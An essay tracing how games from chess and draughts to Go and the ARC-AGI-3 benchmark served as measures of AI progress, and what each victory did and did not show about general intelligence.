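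Hsu thought a machine like Deep Blue could master shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, but that Go might remain well beyond computers in the near future. A Go player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position. Looking six half-moves ahead with perfect pruning therefore means scoring about 31 million final positions, compared with 86,000 in chess. Speed could have made up for the difference, but nobody knew how to write a fast, reliable evaluation function for Go. Counting pieces gives a rough idea of who is ahead in chess, but in Go most of the stones stay on the board, and their value depends on whether whole groups survive. Programs became strong at Go only after researchers found ways for them to learn to judge positions.

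## Why researchers and the public treated chess as the measure of progress

Like chess, draughts, Nim and Go have exact rules and clear winners, and early AI researchers experimented with all three. Ensmenger, a historian of computing, concludes that the rules of chess alone cannot explain why it became the field's standard. His explanation is mostly social. Chess already had prestige, written records, ratings and tournaments that computer researchers could use from the start.

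### What chess offered researchers

Chess was famous in Europe and America as a game for clever people, while few people outside Asia played Go. The public had been hearing about chess machines since 1770, when Wolfgang von Kempelen built the Mechanical Turk to entertain the Empress Maria Theresa. The Turk, a figure in robes and a turban, appeared to play by clockwork, but a human player was hidden inside. It beat Benjamin Franklin and Napoleon. A contest between a person and a thinking machine was therefore a familiar story long before the first chess programs.

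Many people in computing also played chess. Turing and Shannon were keen amateurs, and one of IBM's early programmers had been US Open champion. Employers stressed an aptitude for chess and music in job advertisements for programmers, and a 1965 article on choosing computer staff recommended looking for "the chess player, the solver of mathematical puzzles". Ensmenger thinks this made the interest in chess self-perpetuating, because firms hired chess players, who assumed that skill at chess meant general intelligence.

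Chess players recorded games in a compact notation, in which "Be5" means that a bishop moves to e5. They had used notation of this kind to publish openings, endgames, puzzles and complete games. A programmer could store the standard openings and, after changing the program, check whether it still solved the puzzles. People who played by post were also used to opponents they never saw, so playing against a computer was not much of a change.

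Ratings were probably the most important advantage of chess as a measure of progress. The US Chess Federation adopted the Elo system in the 1960s, and programs could earn ratings by playing rated people. Researchers in language or automated reasoning had nothing comparable. *Computer Chess*, a 1994 article on the Dr. Dobb's website, shows how useful the scale was. The best programs had gained about 40 points a year, and the best people about two. Extended forward, the two trends met in 1997 at a rating of about 2820. Deep Blue beat Kasparov that year, and his rating was very close to that figure. The article suggested that IBM's new parallel machine might beat the champion as early as 1994, but the extrapolation proved more accurate.

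This forecast was excellent for chess but contained no information about anything else. The article said the victory would mean "sadly, not much" for other areas of AI. It named speech, robotics and common-sense reasoning as the next challenges and noted that nobody had a similar scale for them. Researchers could therefore measure progress precisely in chess but hardly at all in the areas that mattered more for general ability, which made it tempting to use chess as a guide to those areas too.

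Faster computers kept the ratings rising, but the gains were much smaller than the increases in speed. Ensmenger overstates them in writing that the performance of minimax programs rose linearly with processing power. The Dr. Dobb's article estimates that, above master level, looking one half-move further ahead added about 100 rating points. If each extra half-move takes six times as much computing, a machine ten times as fast gains only about 130 points. Progress looked steady because computer speed was growing exponentially.

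### Tournaments and the Cold War

In the 1960s organisers began holding computer chess tournaments modelled on human ones. The events drew crowds and gave programmers a deadline and a result. They were especially valuable after the Lighthill report, when AI funding was short but chess programmers could still show that their programs beat stronger opponents every year. From the late 1970s hobbyists joined in, because a chess program could run on even the smallest home computer. Peter Jennings's Microchess needed only 1,024 bytes of memory, and its home computer versions sold more than 50,000 copies.

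International matches added political interest to computer chess. In the first match between two computer programs, played by telegraph in 1966–67, the Moscow program beat Stanford's. After Bobby Fischer of the United States took the world title from Boris Spassky of the Soviet Union in 1972, the public needed little explanation of why a contest between American and Soviet chess computers mattered. The *Wall Street Journal* was still writing about "chess diplomacy" in 1978.

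The publicity did not necessarily bring money for research. In the 1970s John McCarthy persuaded a manager at DARPA, the American defence research agency, that a student's thesis on chess combinations would help explain how to recognise complex patterns in general. The manager agreed to support the work, but asked that the student "kindly not acknowledge our support" when he published it. McCarthy thought funders were afraid of looking frivolous.

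### The fruit fly of artificial intelligence

Researchers who had to defend their work on chess often compared the game to the fruit fly, *Drosophila*. McCarthy (1989), in *The Fruitfly on the Fly*, credited the comparison to Alexander Kronrod, a mathematician at the Moscow institute that played the telegraph match. Physicists there complained that he was using computer time on a game, and he may have made the comparison in reply. McCarthy thought this was probably in 1966, while Ensmenger gives 1965.

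Kronrod's comparison of chess to fruit flies implied that cheap, quick experiments on chess would reveal mechanisms of thought that also work elsewhere. The geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan began his famous experiments on fruit flies in about 1910. A scientist can keep a thousand flies in a bottle and breed a new generation in two weeks. Morgan's findings also applied to larger animals, because they inherit features by the same basic mechanism.

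*Chess as the Drosophila of artificial intelligence* (1982), a note from McCarthy's files, lists three advantages of chess for AI research. Researchers can easily compare a program with people, and they have many test positions for which they know the right move. Chess also involves only some of the mechanisms that general intelligence requires, so researchers can study those mechanisms separately.

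The last advantage is a good reason to experiment on chess, but also a reason not to use it as a measure of general intelligence. *Some Drosophilae of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, 1989) pointed out that geneticists study fruit flies without wanting better ones. By the same reasoning, a stronger chess program was not valuable in itself. An experiment succeeded if it taught researchers something they could use elsewhere, even if the program lost. The public and many programmers, however, judged programs by whether they won.

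In a 1981 interview reproduced on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Artificial Intelligence* page, Donald Michie called the study of computer chess the most important scientific study then going on in the world. He expected it to lead to the engineering of knowledge, much as work on flies had led to genetic engineering. The claim was extravagant, but Michie meant the scientific study of chess, which he said went far beyond building programs.

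### Dreyfus's game against Mac Hack

The case of Hubert Dreyfus shows most clearly how people used chess results to settle larger arguments. In his 1965 report, he wrote that no chess program could yet play even amateur chess, and mentioned that a ten-year-old had beaten one. He was describing the programs of the time, but he also predicted that computers would have limited success at chess.

In 1967 AI researchers arranged a game between Dreyfus and MIT's new program, Mac Hack, and Dreyfus lost. The newsletter of a professional group for AI researchers ran a headline that ended, "But the Machine Can Beat Dreyfus". According to Ensmenger, people in the field widely used the game to deflect his criticism.

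Dreyfus's loss to Mac Hack showed that his description of chess programs was out of date. The program could play amateur chess, and he had not expected such quick improvement. But he had never claimed to be a good player, so beating him required no great skill, and the result fitted his prediction of limited success.

Dreyfus argued mainly that people notice what matters in a situation without checking every possibility, and that programs could not do this. Mac Hack won by searching thousands of positions. To answer Dreyfus, its makers would have needed to show that it picked out what mattered as people do, or that its method also worked for problems such as understanding a story. The Computer History Museum makes a similar point about Deep Blue, saying that its reliance on brute force made its victory irrelevant to the larger project of general AI.

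### The Fredkin Prize and IBM

In 1980 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin offered $100,000 to the makers of the first program to beat the reigning world champion. IBM's Deep Blue team received the prize in 1997. The money probably mattered little to IBM. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's builders, estimated before the match that development would cost about a million dollars, ten times the prize. The prize mainly gave official support to the idea that beating the champion was the goal. Ensmenger thinks it strengthened the field's narrow focus on beating people.

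*Thinking Machines*, in the magazine Distillations, says IBM also took part because it wanted to use the publicity to sell computers. The winner of the 1997 match was to receive $700,000 and the loser $400,000. IBM took the machine apart soon afterwards, although a company that mainly wanted a research tool would have had reason to keep it running.

McCarthy (1989), in *Making Computer Chess More Scientific*, recalled that IBM stopped its AI research in 1959 and did no work under that name until 1983. He suspected this was partly because an executive feared the public would find AI threatening, though he admitted that a historian might correct his account. If he was right, concern for its image contributed to IBM's decision to drop AI in 1959, and later led it to promote a chess machine in 1997.

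### How the press presented the 1997 match

*Newsweek* put Kasparov's 1997 match against Deep Blue on its cover with the words "The Brain's Last Stand". The issue was dated 5 May, six days before the last game, so the magazine had decided what a defeat would mean before it happened. Ensmenger nevertheless presents the cover as a reaction to Kasparov's defeat, as does Kasparov in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, in The New York Review of Books.

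Publicity for the match presented Deep Blue and Kasparov as equal opponents. Tech Monitor described a fact sheet that compared them like heavyweight boxers. Deep Blue was six feet five inches tall and weighed 1.4 tons, while Kasparov was five feet ten and weighed 176 pounds. The sheet even listed his 50 billion nerve cells as his "processors". It was a joke, but it encouraged readers to think of the machine as a rival mind, only built differently. The jacket of a later book about the match, by the tournament organiser Monty Newborn, was more solemn, ranking Deep Blue's victory above the Wright brothers' first flight and the moon landing.

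Reactions to Kasparov's loss to Deep Blue varied more than the headlines suggested. He recalled astonishment and grief among people who saw it as a symbol of human submission to the computer. Others shrugged, surprised that people could still compete with computers at all. Deep Blue's builders did not claim that their machine was intelligent, and they pointed out that, unlike Kasparov, it would not flee a burning building.

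The *New York Times* had asked Drew McDermott, an AI researcher who knew that chess was a narrow problem, to comment. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997), the longer version of his article, he admitted that a year earlier he had wrongly told his students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players.

### The charge that competition diverted research

A month after the match, McCarthy (1997) complained in *AI as Sport* that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding flies to race. He wrote that there would have been some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

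McCarthy named abilities that tournament programmers had neglected. People consider only a few promising moves, whereas the winning programs examined nearly all of them. An early Soviet program could reject a move because a similar move had failed in a similar position, but later programs rejected the same bad moves millions of times. People also divide a position into parts, such as the two sides of the board, and study each one before considering how the parts affect each other.

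He illustrated the last ability with an imaginary board 8 squares deep and 32 wide. If it contains four separate struggles, each with 35 possible moves, a person can study them one at a time, which takes about four times as much work as an ordinary position. A program that treats the board as a whole has 140 possible moves. To look six half-moves ahead with perfect pruning, it must score about 5.5 million final positions, 64 times the 86,000 for an ordinary board.

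An endgame position illustrates what McCarthy thought researchers were missing. In 1974 Hans Berliner described a position in which White wins by walking the king around a wall of pawns to capture one from behind. Black's king cannot interfere because it has to stay near a white pawn to stop it from becoming a queen. A person can see this plan without working out each of Black's moves. Berliner used the position to argue that programs needed an overall strategy, since a program that looked only five half-moves ahead would just move its king towards the centre. In 1989 McCarthy gave the position to several programs at the world computer championship, and all of them solved it in three to twenty seconds by brute force, without the planning Berliner had thought necessary.

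Jonathan Schaeffer, who wrote chess and draughts programs, made a similar charge. In a 1989 article that Ensmenger quotes, he and Mikhail Donskoy regretted that computer chess had been "given such a powerful idea so early", meaning brute-force search. Two years later, on the panel recorded in *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991), he said most work on chess programs was "engineering, not science". A programmer could expect to win more games by making the move generator 10 per cent faster, so few people spent years on programs that learned.

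McCarthy also blamed sport and commerce for secrecy among chess programmers. The Computer History Museum, by contrast, says programmers freely shared their main innovations at tournaments. Both could be true, because a programmer can explain a trick to a rival without writing a paper useful to researchers in other fields.

The evidence that chess diverted AI research more broadly is weaker. Ensmenger argues that chess overshadowed other problems and methods, but DARPA did not want its name on a chess thesis, and David Wilkins told the 1991 panel that chess research lacked funding. Herbert Simon excused his failed ten-year forecast by saying that fewer researchers had worked on chess than he had expected. By the 1980s, the field's money and attention had moved to expert systems, which applied large sets of rules supplied by specialists. Regan recalls in *Chess and Informatics* (2017) that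 AI students had been advised, "Don't do chess". Competition probably diverted only people who were already working on chess.

It is also uncertain what researchers would have achieved without the focus on tournaments. In a 2005 forum post quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, the chess programmer Anthony Cozzie pointed out that tournaments did not stop anyone from studying chess in other ways. Robert Levinson, for example, built Morph, a program that looked only one move ahead and learned patterns from its own games. But he conceded in 1991 that AI alternatives to brute force had not fared well. The neglected methods may have needed more time, or more computing power than anyone had.

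Cozzie also disputed McCarthy's claim that Deep Blue used many millions of times as much computing as a person. The claim holds if only the positions a player consciously considers are counted, but recognising patterns takes computing too. In 1998 Moravec roughly estimated that the whole brain does the equivalent of 100 trillion calculations a second, compared with about 3 trillion for Deep Blue's chess chips. If these figures are even roughly right, Deep Blue's method was very different from a person's but not nearly as wasteful as McCarthy suggested.

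### What computer chess contributed

Schaeffer listed several contributions from work on chess. It had shown how far brute force could go and how badly slow, elaborate AI methods worked when a program had to answer quickly. It had also helped develop iterative deepening, in which a program searches one half-move ahead, then starts again and searches two, then three, until its time runs out. If each level takes six times as long as the one before, all the earlier searches together add only about 20 per cent to the time of the last one. The program always has a move ready and can use each search to choose a better order for the next. The same method works for puzzles and other problems where nobody knows beforehand how far the program must look.

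*AI Game-Playing Techniques* (Nau 1999), a summary of another panel, reports that early research on alpha-beta pruning helped lay the foundation for theories of heuristic search, which were useful in many areas of AI. Several panelists added that minimax search itself has few uses outside games. The distinction is sensible, since most problems have no opponent who replies to each move, but many require a program to decide which possibilities it can safely ignore.

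Not every later use of search came from chess. The Computer History Museum mentions the A* algorithm, which finds routes in navigation apps, as an example of the lasting value of search, but researchers invented A* for the robot Shakey.

Competition may also have had scientific value. Tony Marsland told the 1991 panel that twenty years of computer championships amounted to a long series of experiments, which had shown clearly which methods worked. He suggested testing theorem provers and translation systems in the same way, and researchers in both fields later set up regular competitions. A competition can identify the better program without revealing why it won, so it complements but does not replace the work McCarthy wanted.

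Ensmenger's claim that computer chess produced little fundamental theory is therefore too strong as a statement about search, but much more convincing about intelligence. None of these contributions explains how people form plans, divide a problem into parts or apply what they know to a new subject. The best-known theory of thought to come from chess, that masters recognise thousands of familiar patterns, came from experiments on people. Ensmenger himself notes that other researchers had cited Simon and Chase's 1973 article on chess skill at least 981 times. Chess did work as a fruit fly for psychologists, because they wanted to understand the players, whoever won.

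Ensmenger also wrote that computer chess had no "second act" like that of the fruit fly, which became useful again when geneticists began to study wild populations. That was fair in 2011, but after the 2018 world championship Kasparov could point to AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself, as evidence that the game was still "a laboratory of cognition".

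## What later victories in games showed about general ability

AlphaZero learned chess by playing itself, whereas people wrote or tuned most of Deep Blue's chess knowledge. Programs that improve by playing are older than both. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote one that learned draughts (checkers in the United States) from its own games. Many people took its win in a 1962 game as a sign that computers would soon outthink humans.

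### Samuel's draughts program

Samuel's program looked ahead by minimax search and scored the final positions with a weighted sum of features, such as the number of pieces on each side. It learned in two ways. First, it stored positions with the scores its search had given them. If a stored position turned up at the end of a later search, the program used the stored score, which already took several further moves into account. Second, when looking ahead gave a position a better score than the weighted sum alone had, the program increased the weights of the features that had been favourable and reduced the others.

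According to IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve*, Arthur Samuel's checkers program had played thousands of games against itself by the time it beat Robert Nealey in 1962. IBM's research newsletter described Nealey as a former Connecticut champion and one of the country's foremost players. Jonathan Schaeffer disputes that description in an account reprinted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, noting that Nealey did not win the state title until 1966 and had not played in the major tournaments.

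Schaeffer checked the game with Chinook, his own much stronger program. The position was level until Nealey moved the last piece guarding his back row, which gave the computer a king for nothing. The computer later blundered, but Nealey missed the chance to draw. He won the rematch, played by post, with one win and five draws. In 1966 the same program that had played Nealey played four games against each of the two contenders for the world championship and lost all eight.

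The reputation of the 1962 game outlasted these defeats. In 1965 Richard Bellman, who had criticised careless talk about thinking machines a few years earlier, thought it safe to predict that draughts would be "completely decidable" within ten years. Magazines in the late 1970s called computers unbeatable at the game. When Schaeffer asked in 1992 why a Canadian agency had refused to fund his research on draughts, an official began by asking, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?"

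The draughts program Chinook won a world championship in 1994. In 2007 its makers at the University of Alberta announced a proof that either side can guarantee a draw from the normal starting position. A program that uses the proof never loses at draughts, but it can't play even a simpler game such as noughts and crosses.

### Backgammon in Monte Carlo

Hans Berliner, who had named the horizon effect, turned to backgammon because the dice make deep search impractical. Two dice give 21 different rolls, and a player can use each one in about 20 ways, so a program must consider about 400 possibilities for one turn and 64 million for three. *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion* (Berliner, 1980) explains that his program BKG 9.8 did almost no searching and relied on judging positions well.

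Berliner had found that programs behave oddly when they use one set of rules for the middle of a game and another for the end. Suppose a chess program scores a king in the corner as +1 in the middle game and −1 in the endgame, and the endgame begins after one more pair of pieces is exchanged. That exchange lowers the score by two points, so the program may spoil its position to avoid it. If the value falls gradually over ten exchanges, each lowers the score by only 0.2, and the incentive to avoid them almost disappears. Berliner built this kind of gradual change into BKG, and the new versions won about 61 per cent of the points against the old one.

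In July 1979 BKG 9.8 beat the new world backgammon champion, Luigi Villa, 7–1 in an exhibition match in Monte Carlo. Berliner called it the first defeat of a world champion by a machine in a recognised intellectual activity, but he acknowledged that the program had better dice and that his analysis confirmed Villa was the better player. He estimated that a good intermediate player had about one chance in three of winning such a short match against a world-class opponent. When he gave the program the 80 positions in which Villa had had a choice, it chose a different move in 29. Its move was clearly better in one of these and clearly worse in seven, and Berliner did not feel he was a strong enough player to judge the other 21.

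The match was good evidence that the program played backgammon well, but no evidence of ability at anything else. The program had taken almost four person-years to build, much of that spent describing features of backgammon. Berliner thought his way of combining features would suit chess too, but someone would have had to supply the chess features.

### Learning from self-play

In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM found a way to avoid much of this work. His program, TD-Gammon, used a small neural network to estimate the chance of winning from any position. It learned by self-play, in which a program plays both sides and uses the results to improve:

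1. The network starts with random settings, so its estimates are worthless.
2. For each roll, the program tries every legal move and picks the one whose resulting position the network rates highest.
3. After each turn, it adjusts the network so that its estimate for the earlier position moves a little towards its estimate for the new one.
4. When the game ends, the program uses the actual result in place of the later estimate.
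5. It plays another game with the adjusted network.

Suppose position A always leads to position B, and B always leads to a win. The network starts by estimating a 50 per cent chance of winning from each position, and each adjustment moves an estimate halfway to its target.

| Games played | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 75% | 93.75% |

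The first game changes only the estimate for B, because B comes just before the win. From the second game on, the estimate for A changes too. Over many games, the updates spread back to the opening, so the program learns which early moves are good without being told.

After about 1.5 million training games, a version of TD-Gammon lost a 40-game series to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point. Leading players changed how they played some opening rolls because of its estimates. This version also used a short search and some features that experts had suggested, so it did not learn everything from scratch.

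Researchers had much less success when they tried similar methods on chess and Go in the 1990s. Backgammon helps a learning program because the dice keep taking it into new positions, even when it plays badly. In a game without dice, a weak program playing itself can repeat the same bad moves. The method was general in principle, but at the time it worked really well only in a game that suited it.

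### Watson on *Jeopardy!* and in medicine

IBM's Watson seemed closer to general ability because the game it played, the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, covered almost any subject. Contestants hear a clue and reply with a question, such as "Who is Bram Stoker?" In February 2011 Watson beat two of the show's most successful players, finishing with $77,147 to Ken Jennings's $24,000 and Brad Rutter's $21,600.

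Watson received each clue as text. It worked out what kind of answer the clue called for, searched a large store of encyclopaedias, news and other documents, and collected hundreds of possible answers. More than a hundred scoring methods then checked each candidate, for example by testing whether its dates fitted the clue. Watson combined the scores into a confidence level and pressed the buzzer only if that level was high enough. It could make strange mistakes, such as answering Toronto when asked for an American city whose airports were named after a hero and a battle of the Second World War.

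IBM promoted medicine as Watson's next use. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson system for advising on cancer treatment, then stopped the project without using the system to treat patients. University of Texas auditors criticised the spending and contracts but did not assess the software. In 2018, the news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents about a separate Watson cancer product. The documents described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations and training on a small number of invented patients. In 2022, IBM agreed to sell most of its Watson health business.

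A quiz clue has a short, agreed answer that usually appears in some reference work. But a cancer patient's record may be incomplete or contradictory, and specialists may disagree about the best treatment even after they see the outcome. IBM had to rebuild much of Watson for medicine, and its success on television was weak evidence of how well the rebuilt version would work.

### AlphaGo

In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest Go players of his generation, by four games to one. Many people had expected computers to take longer to reach this level. According to the Computer History Museum, the investor Kai-Fu Lee called the result China's "Sputnik moment" and argued that it led the country to put billions of dollars into AI.

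AlphaGo solved the problem that had held back earlier Go programs, which lacked a good way to judge a position. One neural network learned to predict strong players' moves from about 30 million positions and then improved through self-play. A second network learned to estimate who would win. The program used the first network to choose which moves to examine, and the second, together with fast trial games, to judge the resulting positions. This was selective search, the method Simon and Newell had expected to produce a chess champion by 1967. AlphaGo learned the rules of thumb that they had expected people to supply.

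A program can play Go at a superhuman level and still misjudge positions that an amateur understands. In 2022 researchers trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a strong open-source program that uses methods similar to AlphaGo's. They found that KataGo often evaluated its large ring-shaped groups as safe when they were about to be captured. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned to exploit this error and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

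### AlphaZero and MuZero

DeepMind then reduced what people had to supply.

| Program | Learned from human games? | Given the rules for looking ahead? | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Yes | Yes | Go |
| AlphaZero, 2017 | No | Yes | Chess, shogi, Go |
| MuZero, 2019 | No | No | Chess, shogi, Go and 57 Atari video games |

Unlike TD-Gammon, AlphaZero trained its network during self-play to favour the moves that its search preferred. The network estimated how promising each move was and who was likely to win. Suppose it gave three moves 50, 30 and 20 per cent. If AlphaZero then searched ahead and found that the second move led to better positions, it might devote 70 per cent of its search to that move. After the game, it would adjust the network to favour the second move in similar positions and to predict the winner more accurately. The improved network then guided a better search,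 which gave the network better examples to learn from.

AlphaZero learned chess by playing 44 million games against itself over nine hours, using thousands of specialised processors. It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, winning 155 and losing six. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

MuZero also had to learn how its actions changed the game. It turned the current position or screen into a set of numbers and learned to predict, for each possible action, the next set of numbers, any points gained, and the likely result. It could then look ahead using these predictions instead of a simulator written by a programmer. MuZero roughly matched AlphaZero at the board games and set a record for average performance on the Atari games.

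### A general method and a general system

AlphaZero and MuZero were general learning methods in that one procedure worked for many games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. The network that beat Stockfish at chess could not play shogi, and the program had to learn shogi starting from random weights. A person who takes up shogi after chess, by contrast, already knows what a threat, a sacrifice and a trap are.

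Game-playing programs also practice far more than people do. Someone who played a one-hour game eight times a day would need about 15,000 years to play 44 million. A computer can play that many because simulating a game takes little computation and the result is certain. No hospital could let a program treat millions of patients at random while it learned.

The method was also useful outside games when researchers could recast a problem as a game. In 2022 DeepMind used a version of AlphaZero to find faster ways to multiply grids of numbers, treating each step of the calculation as a move and fewer steps as the goal. It also adapted MuZero to compress video for YouTube. Shannon had hoped for this kind of transfer when he chose chess in 1950. But in each case people recognised that the problem could be treated as a game, defined the score and trained a new network.

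### Language models at chess

A single large language model can write software, translate and discuss case law, but it plays chess far worse than a program that can do nothing else. In August 2025 OpenAI's o3 won an eight-model chess tournament, the first held by Game Arena, a project of Google and its data-science website Kaggle. The models worked only from text, without tools or any check that their moves were legal. Chessdom (2025) gives o3 an estimated human rating of 1686 and the runner-up, xAI's Grok 4, 1395. By the formula used for human players, someone rated 1686 would score about one point in 940 games against an opponent rated 2875, which was Deep Blue's performance rating.

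Other tests gave lower figures. In *LLM Chess* (2025), where models could ask for a list of legal moves, o3 on a low reasoning setting rated 758, and only the strongest reasoning models consistently beat an opponent that moved at random. The 900-point gap between the two ratings for o3 partly reflects the setting and the rating scales, but *LLM Chess* also found that results changed a good deal with the format of the prompt. Across more than 800 games in *ChessArena* (2026), none of 13 models beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates amateur players.

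Newer models played chess better than earlier ones but were still far weaker than chess engines. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reported in February that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess table, well ahead of the previous generation. Elsewhere, the highest ratings in July 2026 were 1149 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1119 for GPT-5.5. Even the best model forfeited up to 8.5 per cent of its games by making an illegal move, and weaker models forfeited up to about a third.

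Kelly, who works for Google DeepMind, argues that language models rely on pattern recognition and "intuition", as human players do. The models write about king safety and pawn structure while choosing a move, but they sometimes move a bishop through a pawn, which a person who understood those ideas would almost never do. A chess engine stores the position exactly and generates only legal moves, whereas a language model has to keep track of the pieces while producing text and sometimes gets their positions wrong.

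Poor chess alone is not strong evidence against general ability, since many capable people play badly. A rating of 1686 is also above the 1500 that Grace quotes for an average player. The illegal moves are more worrying, because keeping track of a changing situation matters in many other tasks. The tests also banned tools, and a model that could run software might use a chess engine.

Researchers at Princeton combined the two kinds of system in a model called Queen, released in October 2026. It contains a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, and a small language model that turns the network's analysis of the position into a move and an explanation. According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026), the engine network alone rated 2987 and Queen 2697. Without the engine, the language model rated 514 and lost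 all 32 of its games. This shows that Queen's grandmaster-level play depends on the engine, though the 514 rating may understate what a small language model could learn, because this one had learned to rely on the engine.

### ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar games

In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation tried to stop narrow systems from scoring well by inventing new games and keeping most of them secret. According to *Schema* (2026), 25 games are public, 55 are semi-private and used in tests the foundation runs, and 55 are reserved for a competition.

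The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can use up to five keys, press an undo button or select a square. The game gives no instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as a win. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, so players need little beyond a basic grasp of objects, shapes and simple physics. They checked that random play could not get past the first level in a million steps.

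People can solve every game, most of them in a few minutes. This does not mean that the average person solves them all. The score compares the number of actions a system takes with a human baseline from people who had never seen the game. If *h* is the baseline for a level and *a* is the system's count, a system slower than the baseline gets

(*h* / *a*)<sup>2</sup>

of the credit. When people need 20 actions, a system that needs 40 gets 25 per cent and one that needs 80 gets about 6 per cent. A very low score can therefore mean that a system wandered about, as well as that it failed. Later levels count for more, and thinking is free, because only actions in the game count.

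*ARC-AGI-3* reports that the leading AI systems all scored below 1 per cent on the benchmark when it launched in March 2026. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, scored 0.43 per cent and 0.18 per cent, according to the blogger ddxgz in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8 per cent and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent. On 3 September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one set-up and 99.9 per cent in another.

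### Why Astra had two scores

The two set-ups used different harnesses, the software around a model that determines what it can use and what it remembers between requests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work.

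| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

The adapter mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even when reasoning was turned off, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The headline is overstated, however, because the adapter provided memory rather than solutions, and the model still had to work out each game.

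The Standard score is the right one for comparing Astra with other models. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9 per cent, achieved with the adapter, with Sol's 7.8, but Sol used the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7. The adapter score may be fairer for comparing Astra with people, who do not forget their reasoning between moves. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* calls the adapter inaccessible to rival developers, whereas TNW says it uses documented features that any developer can call. Both can be true if outsiders can use those features only with OpenAI's models. TNW also reports that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2 per cent to clearing every level when it used a harness from Nvidia, but does not say which games it played.

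### Why ARC Prize did not call it general intelligence

OpenAI wrote that Astra "saturates" the test. Its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might later say artificial general intelligence (AGI) was created around the time of this model. ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence was lacking. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and the games in the test cover only some skills. The games are closed and deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Nothing happens until the player acts, and every level has a definite way to win.

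The result is still much stronger evidence of general ability than Deep Blue's victory or AlphaGo's. Astra is a general-purpose model, and it learned unfamiliar games while playing them, without millions of practice runs on each. ARC Prize found that it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and that it wrote the rules of each game in its own shorthand and used them to plan.

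Efficiency in actions leaves out the cost of thinking. If the bill for the 99.9 per cent run covered 55 games, each game cost about $340, though a person can usually solve one in minutes. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 meant to test reasoning more than perception, but *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines results. If so, part of the rise may come from models getting better at reading a grid of numbers as a picture, which people do without effort.

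The score also doesn't show how much a model practised on similar games during training. The foundation believes this problem affected its two earlier tests. In one check, Google's Gemini 3 used the right colour names for the test's number codes, although nobody had told it the code or named the test. The foundation then tried to make the private games different from the public ones.

Astra's progress elsewhere was uneven. TNW reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found Astra invented far fewer answers on a knowledge test than its predecessor, but did worse at banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives the new model's results on legal, financial and office work, but no score for ARC-AGI-3, where an earlier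 score of 99.9 per cent had left almost no room for improvement.

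## Whether the standard was moved after each success

ARC Prize's refusal to call Astra generally intelligent had many precedents. Machines had already proved theorems, won at draughts and chess, and passed for human in typed conversation. After each success, somebody explained why it did not show intelligence. Some people conclude that the tests were sound and that observers raised the standard because they disliked the results.

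### The AI effect

People who think the standard was moved call the pattern the AI effect, the tendency to stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The historian Pamela McCorduck wrote in *Machines Who Think* that every time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good draughts, "there was a chorus of critics to say, 'that's not thinking'" (quoted in François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence*, 2019).

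Writers usually credit the shortest version of the claim that the standard keeps moving to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, quoting him as saying "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet". In the *CV* on his website, Tesler corrects this to "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet", which he said in about 1970. The popular wording could describe a harmless habit of no longer calling a technology AI once it becomes ordinary. Tesler was making a sharper point about people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence. For them, anything a machine or an animal can do must be something other than intelligence, so no test result could change their minds.

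Turing wrote in 1950 that critics would accept everything machines had done so far and then insist that no machine would ever do some further thing. His examples included having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, learning from experience, using words properly and enjoying strawberries and cream.

### The standards of 1950

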